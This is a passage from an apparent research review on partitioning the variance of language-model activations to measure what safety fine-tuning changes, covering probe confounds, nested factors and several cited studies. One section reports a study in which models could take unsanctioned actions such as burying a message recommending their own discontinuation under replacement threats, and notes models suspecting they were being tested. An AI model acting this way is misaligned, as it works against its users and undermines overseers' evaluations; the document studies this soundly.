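The share of variance explained by harmfulness doubles, but harmful and harmless requests lie exactly as far apart as before. Both models read the same requests, so the activations must have changed, and premise 3 is literally correct here. However, the rise does not show that the model represents harmfulness more strongly, though a researcher would naturally interpret it that way.

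Wang and colleagues' results probably include a real example of one factor's share rising because another factor's variance fell. The share of spatial relation rises from 12.1% in the T5 vector to 21.3% after the transformation, and they suggest that the diffusion transformer amplifies information about the relation. But the ratio of the relation's share to the unexplained share barely changes, from 12.1/26.8 = 0.45 to 21.3/46.6 = 0.46. The same ratio stays at about 0.17 for the colour of the second object and falls from 1.40 to 0.32 for its shape. These numbers are consistent with a transformation that mainly suppresses the second object's shape and leaves the relation as strong as before, relative to the unexplained variance.

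Wang and colleagues also report a measure that reduces this problem, partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_remainder)

The denominator of partial η² excludes the other factors. For spatial relation, partial η² is 0.31 both before and after the transformation. But in the harmfulness example, it still rises from 10/40 = 0.25 to 10/30 = 0.33, because the remainder shrinks too.

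Reporting the sums of squares themselves would show that harmfulness stayed at 10, but they depend on the overall scale of the activations. Song and Zhong found that the average length of GPT-2's activations grows more than a hundredfold across its layers. If fine-tuning only made every activation at a layer 10% longer, all the sums of squares would rise by 21%, including the one for harmfulness.

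### Changes that no share can detect

Several kinds of change leave every share exactly the same. Suppose that fine-tuning turns each activation x into

x′ = s Q x + v

where s is a positive number that rescales all activations equally, Q is a rotation, and v is a constant vector. The mean becomes sQμ + v, so the constant vector cancels when the researcher subtracts the mean:

x′ − μ′ = s Q (x − μ)

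A rotation does not change lengths, and scaling by s multiplies every squared length by s². The terms for topic, harmfulness, the interaction, the remainder and the total are therefore all multiplied by s², which cancels when each share is calculated.

Each of these changes can still affect what the model writes. The output matrix W turns the final activation into a score for each possible first word. Suppose the model chooses between only two words, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful answer. If the refusal word scores 1 point lower than the helpful word for a harmful request and 5 points lower for a harmless one, the model refuses the harmful request 27% of the time and the harmless one 0.7% of the time. Fine-tuning could add a constant vector v to the final activation, where W × v raises the refusal word's score by 3 points relative to the helpful word's. The model would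 then refuse the harmful request 88% of the time and the harmless one 12% of the time, with no change in any variance share.

Doubling the final activation instead would double the difference between the scores and lower the refusal rate for the harmful request from 27% to 12%. Rotating the activations can change all the scores, because W still uses the old directions.

Adding a constant vector to every activation counts as a change in representation under some of the earlier claims but not others. The activations keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and a newly trained probe would work as well as before. But their values have changed, so premise 4 would wrongly imply that fine-tuning had altered only the outputs.

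The invariance applies only to the layer where the change has this exact form. Later layers process activations nonlinearly, so a constant vector added in layer 10 could alter the shares in layer 20. Measuring only layer 10 could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring only layer 20.

### Large dimensions, layers, tokens and distance measures

A few numbers in an activation can be much larger than the rest. If one of 4,096 columns has a standard deviation of 100 and the others each have 1, that column accounts for 71% of the total variance. The partition would mostly describe this column, whether or not the model relies on it. Kobak and colleagues excluded neurons with very high firing rates for a similar reason.

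Houghton and colleagues dealt with such dimensions by dividing each column by its standard deviation. In Pythia-1.4B, this lowered the share of the noun–verb factor from 0.124 to 0.086. In a model of similar size trained on child-directed and other simple text, the share hardly changed, from 0.051 to 0.050. These are shares of the structure due to words and word classes, excluding variation between contexts. A comparison of a base and a tuned model should use the same standard deviations for both, because rescaling each separately would add another scale that changes with training. Dividing columns by different numbers also allows a rotation to affect the shares.

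The variance along a direction doesn't reliably predict its effect on the output. Houghton and colleagues calculated each factor's share of the variance before and after the output matrix turned the activations into word scores. The noun–verb factor's share rose from 0.069 to 0.142 in one small model, and the subject–object factor's share fell from 0.078 to 0.026 in another. The output matrix amplifies some directions more than others, so a small harm effect can affect the output more than a large topic effect. Measuring the variance of the scores would account for this, but would no longer describe the earlier layers.

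The result also depends heavily on which token the researcher records. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 70–88% of the squared difference at the added word's own token was specific to the word, compared with about 15% just before the answer. The shared part was larger than the word-specific part only from layer 12 onwards. An analysis at the word's own token would have suggested that the model has little shared response to harmful words.

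Christensen and colleagues found that two models that predict equally well can also differ in where they store information. They trained two small transformers on the same artificial data, one of which could attend back only eight tokens at a time. Changing the internal state at the last few tokens of the prompt produced the intended behaviour in 99% of trials in the restricted model but only 9% in the other, which stored little of the relevant information at those tokens. If fine-tuning moved information about harmfulness from one token to another, a partition at a single token could show a gain or loss even though the information had only moved.

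A factor's share can change with the choice of denominator even when the activations are the same. In Pythia-1.4B, the noun–verb factor accounts for 8.6% of the structure due to words and word classes, but 2.4% of the whole activation, most of which varies with context. Both numbers are correct, but a study that reported one for the base model and the other for the tuned model would appear to show a large effect of fine-tuning even if the activations had not changed.

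A researcher can also use a measure of dissimilarity other than squared distance. Wang and colleagues give a general procedure that starts from the distances between all pairs of activations. Cosine distance, for example, depends only on the angle between two activations, measured from the origin. It does not change when their lengths change, but it can change when the same vector is added to every activation, because the shift alters the angles. No single distance measure detects every change that could affect the outputs.

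### The base model as a reference

One way to restore a fixed reference signal is to predict the base model's activations from the tuned model's activations for the same requests. A high R² would mean that the tuned model has kept most of the variation in the base model's activations. But the regression would not detect a new refusal signal unrelated to anything in the base model, which is what safety fine-tuning is supposed to add. R² would also be perfect if fine-tuning had shrunk the topic effect without erasing it, because regression weights can undo the shrinkage.

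A simpler option is to divide the tuned model's sums of squares by the base model's total. In the example with the changing denominator, harmfulness would account for 10/100 in both models. This removes the misleading increase but still does not show whether the harm effect has changed direction.

The tuned-minus-base difference avoids more of these problems. For each request k, the researcher subtracts the base model's activation from the tuned model's:

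d_k = t_k − b_k

The same decomposition applies to d. Its mean is the constant shift between the models, and its harm effect is the tuned model's harm effect minus the base model's. The next table compares three measures for five hypothetical changes, each made to a base model with sums of squares of 10 for harmfulness, 60 for topic and 30 for the remainder. In the third row, the topic and remainder vectors shrink without changing direction.

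| Change after fine-tuning | Harm share | Harm sum of squares | Harm part of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation gains the same vector | 10% → 10% | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| Every activation doubles in length | 10% → 10% | 10 → 40 | 10 |
| Topic and remainder both shrink to 20 | 10% → 20% | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| The harm effect doubles in length | 10% → 31% | 10 → 40 | 10 |
| The harm effect turns by 90 degrees | 10% → 10% | 10 → 10 | 20 |

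The last row shows the most serious failure of the original test. The harm effect could turn from a direction that later layers don't use to one that triggers refusal, and its share would stay at 10%. The difference detects this change. It also distinguishes a general doubling from a doubling of the harm effect alone. The harm part is 10 in both cases, but a general doubling also produces a topic part of 60 and a remainder of 30.

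A researcher should report the mean of d, the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, and the raw size of each variance component as well as its share. Even if harmfulness accounts for 80% of the variance in d, d could be tiny compared with the base model's activations. Any further training would also produce some difference, so attributing the harmfulness component to safety fine-tuning requires a comparison with control fine-tuning.

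Subtracting activations only makes sense if each number has the same role in both models. This is a reasonable assumption for most fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, but not for two models trained separately. Even with fine-tuning, the activations at one layer could rotate while the later weights change to undo the rotation. The difference in activations would then be large even though the two models gave identical answers.

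## When prompt factors are correlated

In the running example, the shares of variance for topic and harmfulness can be added without counting any variance twice, because every topic has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Real prompt collections rarely have this balance. Their harmful requests also differ from the harmless ones in subject, vocabulary, phrasing and source, so most of the variance that harmfulness explains can also be explained by these other differences.

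### Why harmfulness is hard to isolate

Researchers usually assemble a test set by combining a collection of harmful requests with a collection of ordinary ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which tests probes for malicious prompts, uses 13 public datasets. Five of them, including AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only malicious prompts, and four, including Dolly and OpenOrca, contain only benign ones. Any difference in style between AdvBench and Dolly is therefore also a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Sometimes researchers also take the label from the source dataset. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted prompts as harmful because they were labeled harmful in WildJailbreak, without judging each one.

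*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how well wording alone distinguishes malicious from benign datasets. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases separated them with 84% to 100% accuracy, and probes exceeded 98%. GPT-4o then made the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still classed 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure fell to 4%, which shows that the probe had mostly learned how AdvBench prompts are phrased.

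Activations contain information beyond a prompt's wording. Both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest contain alarming words, and in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes beat the best text-only classifier on it by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from two other collections, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful, so they partly detect how harmful a request sounds.

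### Order of entry and types of sums of squares

Suppose a set contains 50 requests about home security, 45 of them harmful, and 50 about gardening, 5 of them harmful. Topic and harmfulness then correlate at 0.8. Suppose also that the two factors move the activation in perpendicular directions, and that in a balanced set topic would explain 45% of the variance and harmfulness 5%. In the unbalanced set, the share credited to harmfulness depends almost entirely on how the researcher divides the variance between the factors.

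| Method | Share credited to harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness entered first | 33.8% |
| Harmfulness entered after topic (unique share) | 1.8% |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley share) | 17.8% |
| Balanced set, any order | 5.0% |

The model is the same in every row. Harmfulness explains 33.8% of the variance when entered first, but 32.0 points of that are shared with topic, and 28.8 of those shared points are there only because topic has a large effect. Even if harmfulness had no effect on the activations, it would explain about 30% of the variance when entered first.

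The correlation between topic and harmfulness affects comparisons before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning doubled the variance due to topic and changed nothing else, harmfulness's share of the total variance would rise from 33.8% to 43.2% when it is entered first. Its unique share would fall from 1.8% to 1.2% because the total had grown. The unique share excludes variance due to topic, but the correlation cuts it to about a third of what it would be with balanced factors, so sampling error can more easily hide a real change.

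Statistical software offers these choices as types of sums of squares. Type I enters the factors in the order the researcher lists them. Type II measures each factor after the other factors, and Type III measures it after the interactions as well. Both give a unique share, but they average over topics differently. Suppose a set has 80 requests about doors and 20 about email accounts, and half of each are harmful. Harmfulness moves the activation by 4 units in the door requests and has no effect in the email requests. Type II weights the topics by size and gives an average effect of 3.2 units, while Type III weights them equally and gives 2. The standard function in R uses Type I by default and SPSS uses Type III, so two researchers who keep the defaults can get different answers from the same activations.

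### Nested factors

Harmfulness is nested in source when every source dataset has only one label. Once the regression includes source, adding harmfulness cannot raise R², because source already determines the label. The unique share of harmfulness is therefore zero, whatever the model's representations are. Entering harmfulness first credits it with every average difference between the two groups of datasets. Adding more prompts from the same sources would not separate the two factors.

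A researcher can still test whether harmful datasets differ from harmless ones more than datasets with the same label differ from each other. With nine single-label datasets, that comparison has nine data points, even if the datasets contain thousands of prompts. Datasets with the same label can differ a great deal. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the two datasets it had trained on but recognised only 15.2% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench.

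### Brain-recording models before and after fine-tuning

Few studies have partitioned variance both before and after fine-tuning. One that did is *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026), an audit of models for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Lin, Wu and Jung fine-tuned three networks (LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE), all pretrained on large EEG collections, on each of four small datasets. The networks had to distinguish rest from mental arithmetic, rested from sleep-deprived people, Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and high from low self-reported stress.

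The researchers cut the recordings into five-second windows and computed one vector per window. They then calculated the share of the variance among the vectors explained by the label and the share explained by the subject (the person recorded). Both shares are marginal, meaning that each is calculated without accounting for the other factor. The table gives the results for LaBraM. A marker is an EEG pattern that earlier research had reliably linked to the label across people.

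| Dataset | Known marker | One label per person | Label share | Subject share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | No | 1.3% → 9.7% | 26.8% → 45.4% |
| Alzheimer's | Yes | Yes | 6.6% → 13.3% | 55.4% → 78.9% |
| Sleep deprivation | No | No | 0.5% → 0.3% | 30.8% → 51.3% |
| Stress | No | Yes | 2.9% → 2.5% | 20.7% → 52.8% |

The subject's share rose in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the six combinations with a known marker, and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points in the other six. These two ranges overlap slightly, between 0.6 and 0.8, although Lin and colleagues write that they do not. The comparison also uses only two datasets with a marker and two without.

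In the Alzheimer's dataset, each person has one diagnosis, so the differences between diagnoses are part of the differences between people. For the fine-tuned LaBraM, subject accounts for 78.9% of the variance, which includes the 13.3% that diagnosis accounts for. The correct partition is 13.3% for diagnosis, 65.6% for other differences between people, and 21.1% for variation within people. The audit's chart adds the marginal shares for subject and diagnosis, which counts the 13.3% twice and leaves a remainder of only 7.8%. If nearly all the variance lay between people, the marginal shares would add up to more than 100%, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

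Nesting also makes the label's share rise automatically with the subject's. Diagnoses assigned at random to the 65 people would still explain, on average, 1/64 of the variance between them. In REVE, the subject's share rose from 46.5% to 80.5%, which would add about 0.5 points to the label's share by chance, and the observed rise was 0.6 points. For stress, analysed in 14 people, the label explained 2.2% of the variance in the fine-tuned CBraMod, less than the 6% or so expected by chance. Lin and colleagues' argument that chance cancels in a before-and-after comparison holds for their baseline of unrelated random vectors, but not when each person has a single label.

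Predictions did not necessarily improve when the label's share grew, either. On the arithmetic dataset, fine-tuning increased the label's share in LaBraM sevenfold, but accuracy on new people was 71.8%, compared with 75.5% for a classifier trained on the original network's vectors. Removing the differences between people from the original vectors helped more, raising accuracy by 6 to 12 points across the three networks. This works because each person both rested and did arithmetic. In the Alzheimer's dataset, the same operation would also remove the diagnosis, because each person has only one.

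Pooling vectors from different copies of a network may be another source of inflation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each network for each held-out fifth of the people, and in a related test they pooled the vectors from the five copies. If they also did this for the partition, differences between the copies would count as differences between people, because each person belongs to only one fifth.

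In a prompt collection, the closest equivalent of a subject is the source dataset. If safety fine-tuning made a model separate AdvBench from Dolly more sharply for any reason, the marginal share of harmfulness would rise, and a researcher could mistake this for a stronger representation of harm. The audit does not show that safety fine-tuning has this effect. Its networks learned a two-way classification from at most 72 recordings per dataset, which is very different from training a language model to refuse.

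### Sampling the factors independently

The remedy for correlated factors is to construct prompts in which they are uncorrelated. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless version that differs only in the words that determine the label, a median of seven words. It keeps both prompts in a pair together in either the training or the test data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows the benefit for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Probes trained on standard data classified over 94% of benchmark-formatted deployment prompts as tests, whereas those trained on pairs that separated format from context learned to recognise the context.

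The UK AI Security Institute applied the remedy on a much larger scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings where they could do something their users would not approve of. In one, an assistant that ranks a chief executive's messages could bury one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors, six of which they called strategic, including a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently. For each of the 628,653 runs, they set every factor at random, independently of the others, so any correlation between factors would be due to chance.

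They then fitted four logistic regressions for each language model and recorded the log-likelihood of each, a measure of how well a regression predicts the observed actions. A is the log-likelihood with the strategic factors, B with the non-strategic factors, C with all 12, and D with none. Subtracting D from the other three gives A′, B′ and C′, the improvements due to the factors. The strategic share is

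(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

This is a Shapley share for two groups of factors. The strategic factors add A′ if they enter first and C′ − B′ if they enter second. Their share of everything the factors explain is the average of these two amounts, (A′ + C′ − B′) / 2, divided by C′. For example, if A′ is 60, B′ is 50 and C′ is 100, the strategic factors add 60 if they enter first and 50 if they enter second, so their share is 55%. In variance partitioning terms, this is their unique part of 50 plus half of the 10 that the two groups share. When the factors are independent, the shared part should be small, so splitting it equally matters much less than it would in an ordinary prompt collection.

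Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the explained behaviour overall, and for 30% to 70% in most models. These figures cover 17 models, because the data for the other six were inconclusive. The researchers found no clear trend with capability, and they say it is unclear whether half is a lot.

Even when prompt factors are independent, their shares of the variance depend on how often the experimenter uses each value. The variance that a two-valued factor produces is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one value. Järviniemi and colleagues gave the model an explicit goal in 89% of runs, because they expected more unsanctioned behaviour in those runs. At that frequency, a factor produces only about 39% of the variance it would produce at 50%. They note that no sampling distribution is the natural one. Similarly, harmfulness will have a smaller share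 in a set with 10% harmful requests than in a set with 50%, even in the same model.

### What a partition of behaviour leaves out

The institute's study partitions variance in models' behaviour, so it cannot show what happens inside them. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 settings, so its behaviour there had no variance to explain. Its activations could still have differed greatly between runs with and without a threat. Conversely, if a safety-tuned model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, harmfulness explains all the variance in its refusals, whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of request in its early layers or only in the last one.

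Claude Opus 4.5 said it suspected or was certain that it was in a test or an artificial scenario in 30% of the transcripts checked, ranging from 2% in one setting to 69% in another. Goal conflicts and threats made such remarks more likely in the Claude 4.5 models. A threat could therefore change a model's behaviour directly or by making it suspect a test, and the strategic share includes both effects. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affects behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence on this.

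In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found a much more uneven partition of behaviour. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the scaffold, the software that organises a model's calls, explained 0.5%. The scaffold had large effects in opposite directions on different models, and these nearly cancel when averaged. With a scaffold that splits a task into parts, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Similarly, a change that raises a prompt factor's effect on some topics and lowers it on others might not show up in the factor's average share.

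### A fully crossed set of prompts

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of prompt components instead of sampling each component independently. They asked 13 small language models to answer personality questionnaires in the role of a described person. For each question, they crossed five personas with five wordings of the persona, five task instructions, five wordings of the question and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E, which gave 3,125 prompts per question. Only the choice of persona should affect the answer, so they treated the effects of the other four components as artefacts.

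The outcome is the model's probability distribution over the five answers. The researchers measured the distance between two distributions by how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far. They then partitioned the squared distances:

share of a component = (SS_total − SS_within) / SS_total

SS_within includes only pairs of prompts with the same version of the component, so the component's share is large if changing its version changes the answers. For many questions, the four artefacts together explained more than the persona did, even in models with 14 billion parameters. In most models, the task instruction and the answer symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did.

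The comparison sets four artefact components against one persona component. If all five had equal effects, the artefacts would account for 80% of the explained variation, so they can easily exceed the 50% threshold that Schwager and colleagues use. The threshold is still reasonable for testing whether a questionnaire score mainly reflects the persona.

Crossing the factors also makes the remaining variance easier to interpret. Schwager and colleagues read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so none of this variance comes from random differences between answers. Whatever the five components don't explain separately must come from interactions between them, and they report that this part was large. The interaction between persona and wording may really be an effect of wording. Different personas describe different people, so the second wording of one need not have anything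 in common with the second wording of another. Wording is then nested in persona, and grouping prompts by wording number would average away much of its effect.

### Combinations that do not exist

Some combinations in a crossed set make no sense. A request for help with a burglary can be made harmless by asking about the user's own door, but it is hard to write a harmful question about boiling an egg or a harmless request for a working nerve agent recipe. The researcher has to leave such topics out, so the results apply only to topics that allow both versions. Forcing the combination changes the question, as when Zhang and colleagues appended "bomb" to unrelated prompts.

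Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty because they could not build all 12 factors into every setting. The email filter, for instance, had neither a threat to the model nor a goal conflict. Where a factor was missing, they set its effect to zero. There were seven such gaps across the six underlying scenarios. Six involved strategic factors, so setting those effects to zero probably lowered the strategic share somewhat.

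### Rewriting that changes several properties

Even when the labels are fully crossed, the prompts can differ in more than the labelled property. *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a subject and main nouns, and keeps each prompt to 12–14 words. But the harmful prompts are direct requests for something dangerous, while the harmless ones have an educational, creative or ambiguous framing. Harmfulness therefore coincides with framing in every pair, and no regression can separate them. Adding harmful requests with an educational framing and direct harmless requests would remove this correlation.

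Even a careful paraphrase can change a prompt's meaning. One persona in Schwager and colleagues' study sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. In a version meant to be equivalent, she struggles financially and is under economic pressure, which could reasonably change her answers to a personality test. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully verify equivalence, and point out that rewording the persona had one of the smallest effects.

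The manipulation can also change how researchers measure the outcome. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gap reflects both the format and the scoring.

### Refusal is an outcome

Adding refusal as another factor is a problematic way to separate a model's response to harm from its decision to refuse. An experimenter can choose whether a request is harmful, but not whether the model refuses it. The model computes its refusal from the prompt, through the same activations that the regression is supposed to explain.

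Using refusal as a predictor would undermine the comparison between a base model and a tuned model. Unique shares can be compared only if the predictors are equally correlated for both models, and the two models refuse different requests. Suppose that half the requests are harmful, and that the base model refuses 30% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, while the tuned model refuses 95% and 5%. The correlation between harmfulness and refusal rises from 0.25 to 0.90, and the multiplier 1 − R_i² in Cain and Watts's formula falls from 0.94 to 0.19. A unique share of 2% for harmfulness would drop to 0.4% even if its standardised effect had not changed. The researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the representation of harm, when it had only made refusals more accurate.

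Analysing only the refused prompts causes a different error, because it can correlate factors that are uncorrelated in the full set. Suppose a set crosses harmfulness with alarming vocabulary, with 100 requests in each of the four cells, and the model refuses any request that is harmful or sounds alarming. Among the 300 refused requests, the two factors correlate at −0.5, because a refused request that doesn't sound alarming must be harmful.

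*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) labels prompts by the model's response. Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated potentially harmful English questions into seven other languages, had three models answer every version, and looked for internal features that predict whether an answer will be harmful. Suppressing these features changed the rate of harmful answers and, in some cases, the language of the answer. The labels suit a study of the model's response, but they would be a poor prompt factor. Translating every question into every language removes the correlation between question content and language, but the response labels would still be correlated with language because the rate of harmful answers varies by language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar limit this problem by selecting the safety features within each language.

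Refusal belongs in the regression as a dependent variable, like the activations, rather than as a predictor alongside the prompt factors. A researcher can partition the variance in activations and in refusals by the same prompt factors, then compare the results. Li and colleagues address the separate question of whether activations predict refusal by testing their probes on harmful requests alone, where harmfulness is constant and only the response varies.

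## What other measurements show about safety fine-tuning

Researchers have studied the internal effects of fine-tuning with methods other than variance partitioning. Their results bear on each of the four claims about change (in arrangement, readable information, use or output). Each result is also a test case for variance partitioning between prompt factors, because one can work out whether the method would have detected it. Only some of the studies compare models before and after safety training; others follow models that lose their safety behaviour, or compare two models that both refuse.

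### Separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests

In 2024 the leading account was that safety fine-tuning sorts requests into two groups. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with something to perform it on. Neither part is unsafe alone; in their English analogy, "design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. During safety fine-tuning, the models learned to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token.

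For each activation x, the researchers compared its distances to the two group means:

τ = ‖x − unsafe mean‖ − ‖x − safe mean‖

After safety training, τ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. Stronger training methods produced a wider gap between the two. Comparisons of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions showed a similar pattern.

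Some of this separation may come from the models' answers, because Jain and colleagues averaged activations over output tokens, and a tuned model answers safe and unsafe inputs differently. Their analysis of the weights avoids this problem. At the last input token in the small models, the change in weights had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones.

Variance partitioning would probably have found the clusters. If τ used squared distances, its averages for safe and unsafe inputs would differ by 2D², where D is the distance between the two means. With N inputs split equally between the groups, the harm sum of squares is ND²/4, so both measures increase with D. The share of variance explained by harmfulness might rise less, because safety training also stretched the unsafe cluster, which adds variance that harmfulness does not explain. In the artificial setting, a single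 direction came to hold about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. A researcher who coded task and object, but not harmfulness, would find much of the effect in the interaction between those two factors.

### Overlapping subspaces

A year later, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama and Qwen models 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, and recorded the activation at the last generated token. For each set, they found the smallest group of directions that held a chosen fraction of the activations' total squared length. They then measured how far two such groups overlap:

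overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

Here Q_A and Q_B contain the k_A and k_B directions for the two prompt sets. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they coincide.

The subspaces for mathematics problems and harmful prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would. In some models, the subspaces for the two sets of harmful prompts overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

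The overlap measure cannot support such a strong conclusion, because two groups of points can vary along exactly the same directions and still have different means, which lets a linear probe separate them easily. The result is evidence against the narrower idea that harmful prompts occupy a separate region that a developer could protect or filter without affecting anything else. It also provides little evidence about what safety training changes, because the comparison of activations included no base model.

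Variance partitioning would have missed the overlap because it measures how much variance a factor explains, not which directions the variance lies in. It also could not have separated the effect of harmfulness from the effect of topic in these prompts, because every harmless prompt was a mathematics problem.

### A fixed dictionary of features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared activations for the same text before and after training. The starting model, Google's Gemma 3 1B IT, was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of extra safety training. Chopra trained four separate copies, one on refusing harmful requests and three on other tasks.

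The study's main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something describable, such as legal disclaimers or bullet points. A feature's value is zero until the activation passes a threshold. The largest dictionary had 262,144 features. Google had trained it on the starting model, and Chopra kept it fixed, so any change in feature values had to come from the activations.

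The table gives the cosine similarity between the starting model and each trained copy at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. A value of 1 means no change in direction.

| Training task | Raw activations | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998, 0.996, 0.980 | 0.898, 0.883, 0.707 |
| Logical inference | 0.996, 0.992, 0.960 | 0.874, 0.830, 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996, 0.993, 0.968 | 0.894, 0.909, 0.708 |
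| Calling software tools | 0.999, 0.995, 0.976 | 0.949, 0.957, 0.873 |

The raw activations hardly changed, but the features changed considerably, especially in the late layer. Some of that change may be an artefact, because the dictionary was fitted to the starting model and may describe the new activations less well.

Chopra also reports that safety training acts earlier in the network than other training, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Safety training switched 30 features on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3.00, while the ratios for the other tasks ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. The analysis selected unusually disruptive directions of change and listed the ten features that each one switched most often. Every published total equals ten times the number of directions, so the ratio of 3.00 reflects only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities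 at layer 7 don't set safety training apart either, since its features changed slightly less there than those for mathematics or logical inference.

Variance could not have been partitioned by harmfulness on these data, because the test texts for the safety task were all harmful prompts. With matched harmless prompts, a researcher could partition the variance of the feature values instead of the raw activations. If the feature dictionary were kept fixed, the results would show which concepts gained or lost variance, which a single share for the whole activation does not show.

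### How these results fit together

The three findings concern different comparisons, so they can all be true of one model. Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The first is always 10, the second is 2 or −2 depending on the prompt's topic, and the third is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on whether the prompt is harmful. Safety fine-tuning changes the third number to ±0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

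| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between harmful and harmless means | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Main direction of variation within each group | Topic | Topic |
| Share of variance due to harmfulness | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Feature that switches on when the third number passes 0.3 | Off for all requests | On for harmful requests |

The clusters are five times as far apart as before, as in the 2024 study. Harmful and harmless requests still vary along the same main direction, so their leading subspaces overlap completely. The cosine between a request's old and new activations is 0.999 because the constant first number dominates it. The dictionary feature, however, was useless before and is now perfectly informative.

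Variance partitioning does well here, because the large constant component that hides the change from the cosine has no effect on the shares.

### Personas in a base model and its tuned version

Some structure that looks like a product of fine-tuning already exists in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as consultants, reviewers, ghosts and tricksters. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the characters differ. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

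For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers repeated the analysis by running the base model on the tuned model's answers. The first three directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model. The similarities for individual character vectors were above 0.99, but this figure may be less informative. If the vectors still contain a large component common to every character, their cosine similarity would be high even if the differences between characters had changed.

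Giving both models the same text removes the effect of different answers, but the comparison then shows how the base model represents a character it reads about, not which character it would adopt by itself. The tuned version had also learned to follow instructions, so the result reflects later training in general and can't be attributed to safety training alone.

The experiment crossed characters with questions, so it suits a variance partition, although the design is unbalanced because the researchers discarded answers that did not stay in character. A partition could report how much variance the characters explain in each model, but equal shares would not show that the directions were the same, which is what the experiment found. A partition could also fail to detect what training did change. Lu and colleagues suggest that later training steers models towards one region of this space of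 characters. If that moves every activation by about the same vector, the shares would barely change.

### Harmfulness stays readable as refusal weakens

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Researchers can use this side effect to test whether recognising harm and refusing it are separate. These experiments study how models lose safety behaviour, so they cannot show directly what the original safety training did.

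The largest study is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers trained linear probes for harmfulness on the original chat models and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

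They read the activations at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows a request and hands the turn to the model. For each place they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests lay:

d′ = (mean score for harmful − mean score for harmless) / standard deviation within the groups

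The separation retained is the new d′ divided by the original d′. The table shows the median for versions that weakened refusal and for versions that kept it.

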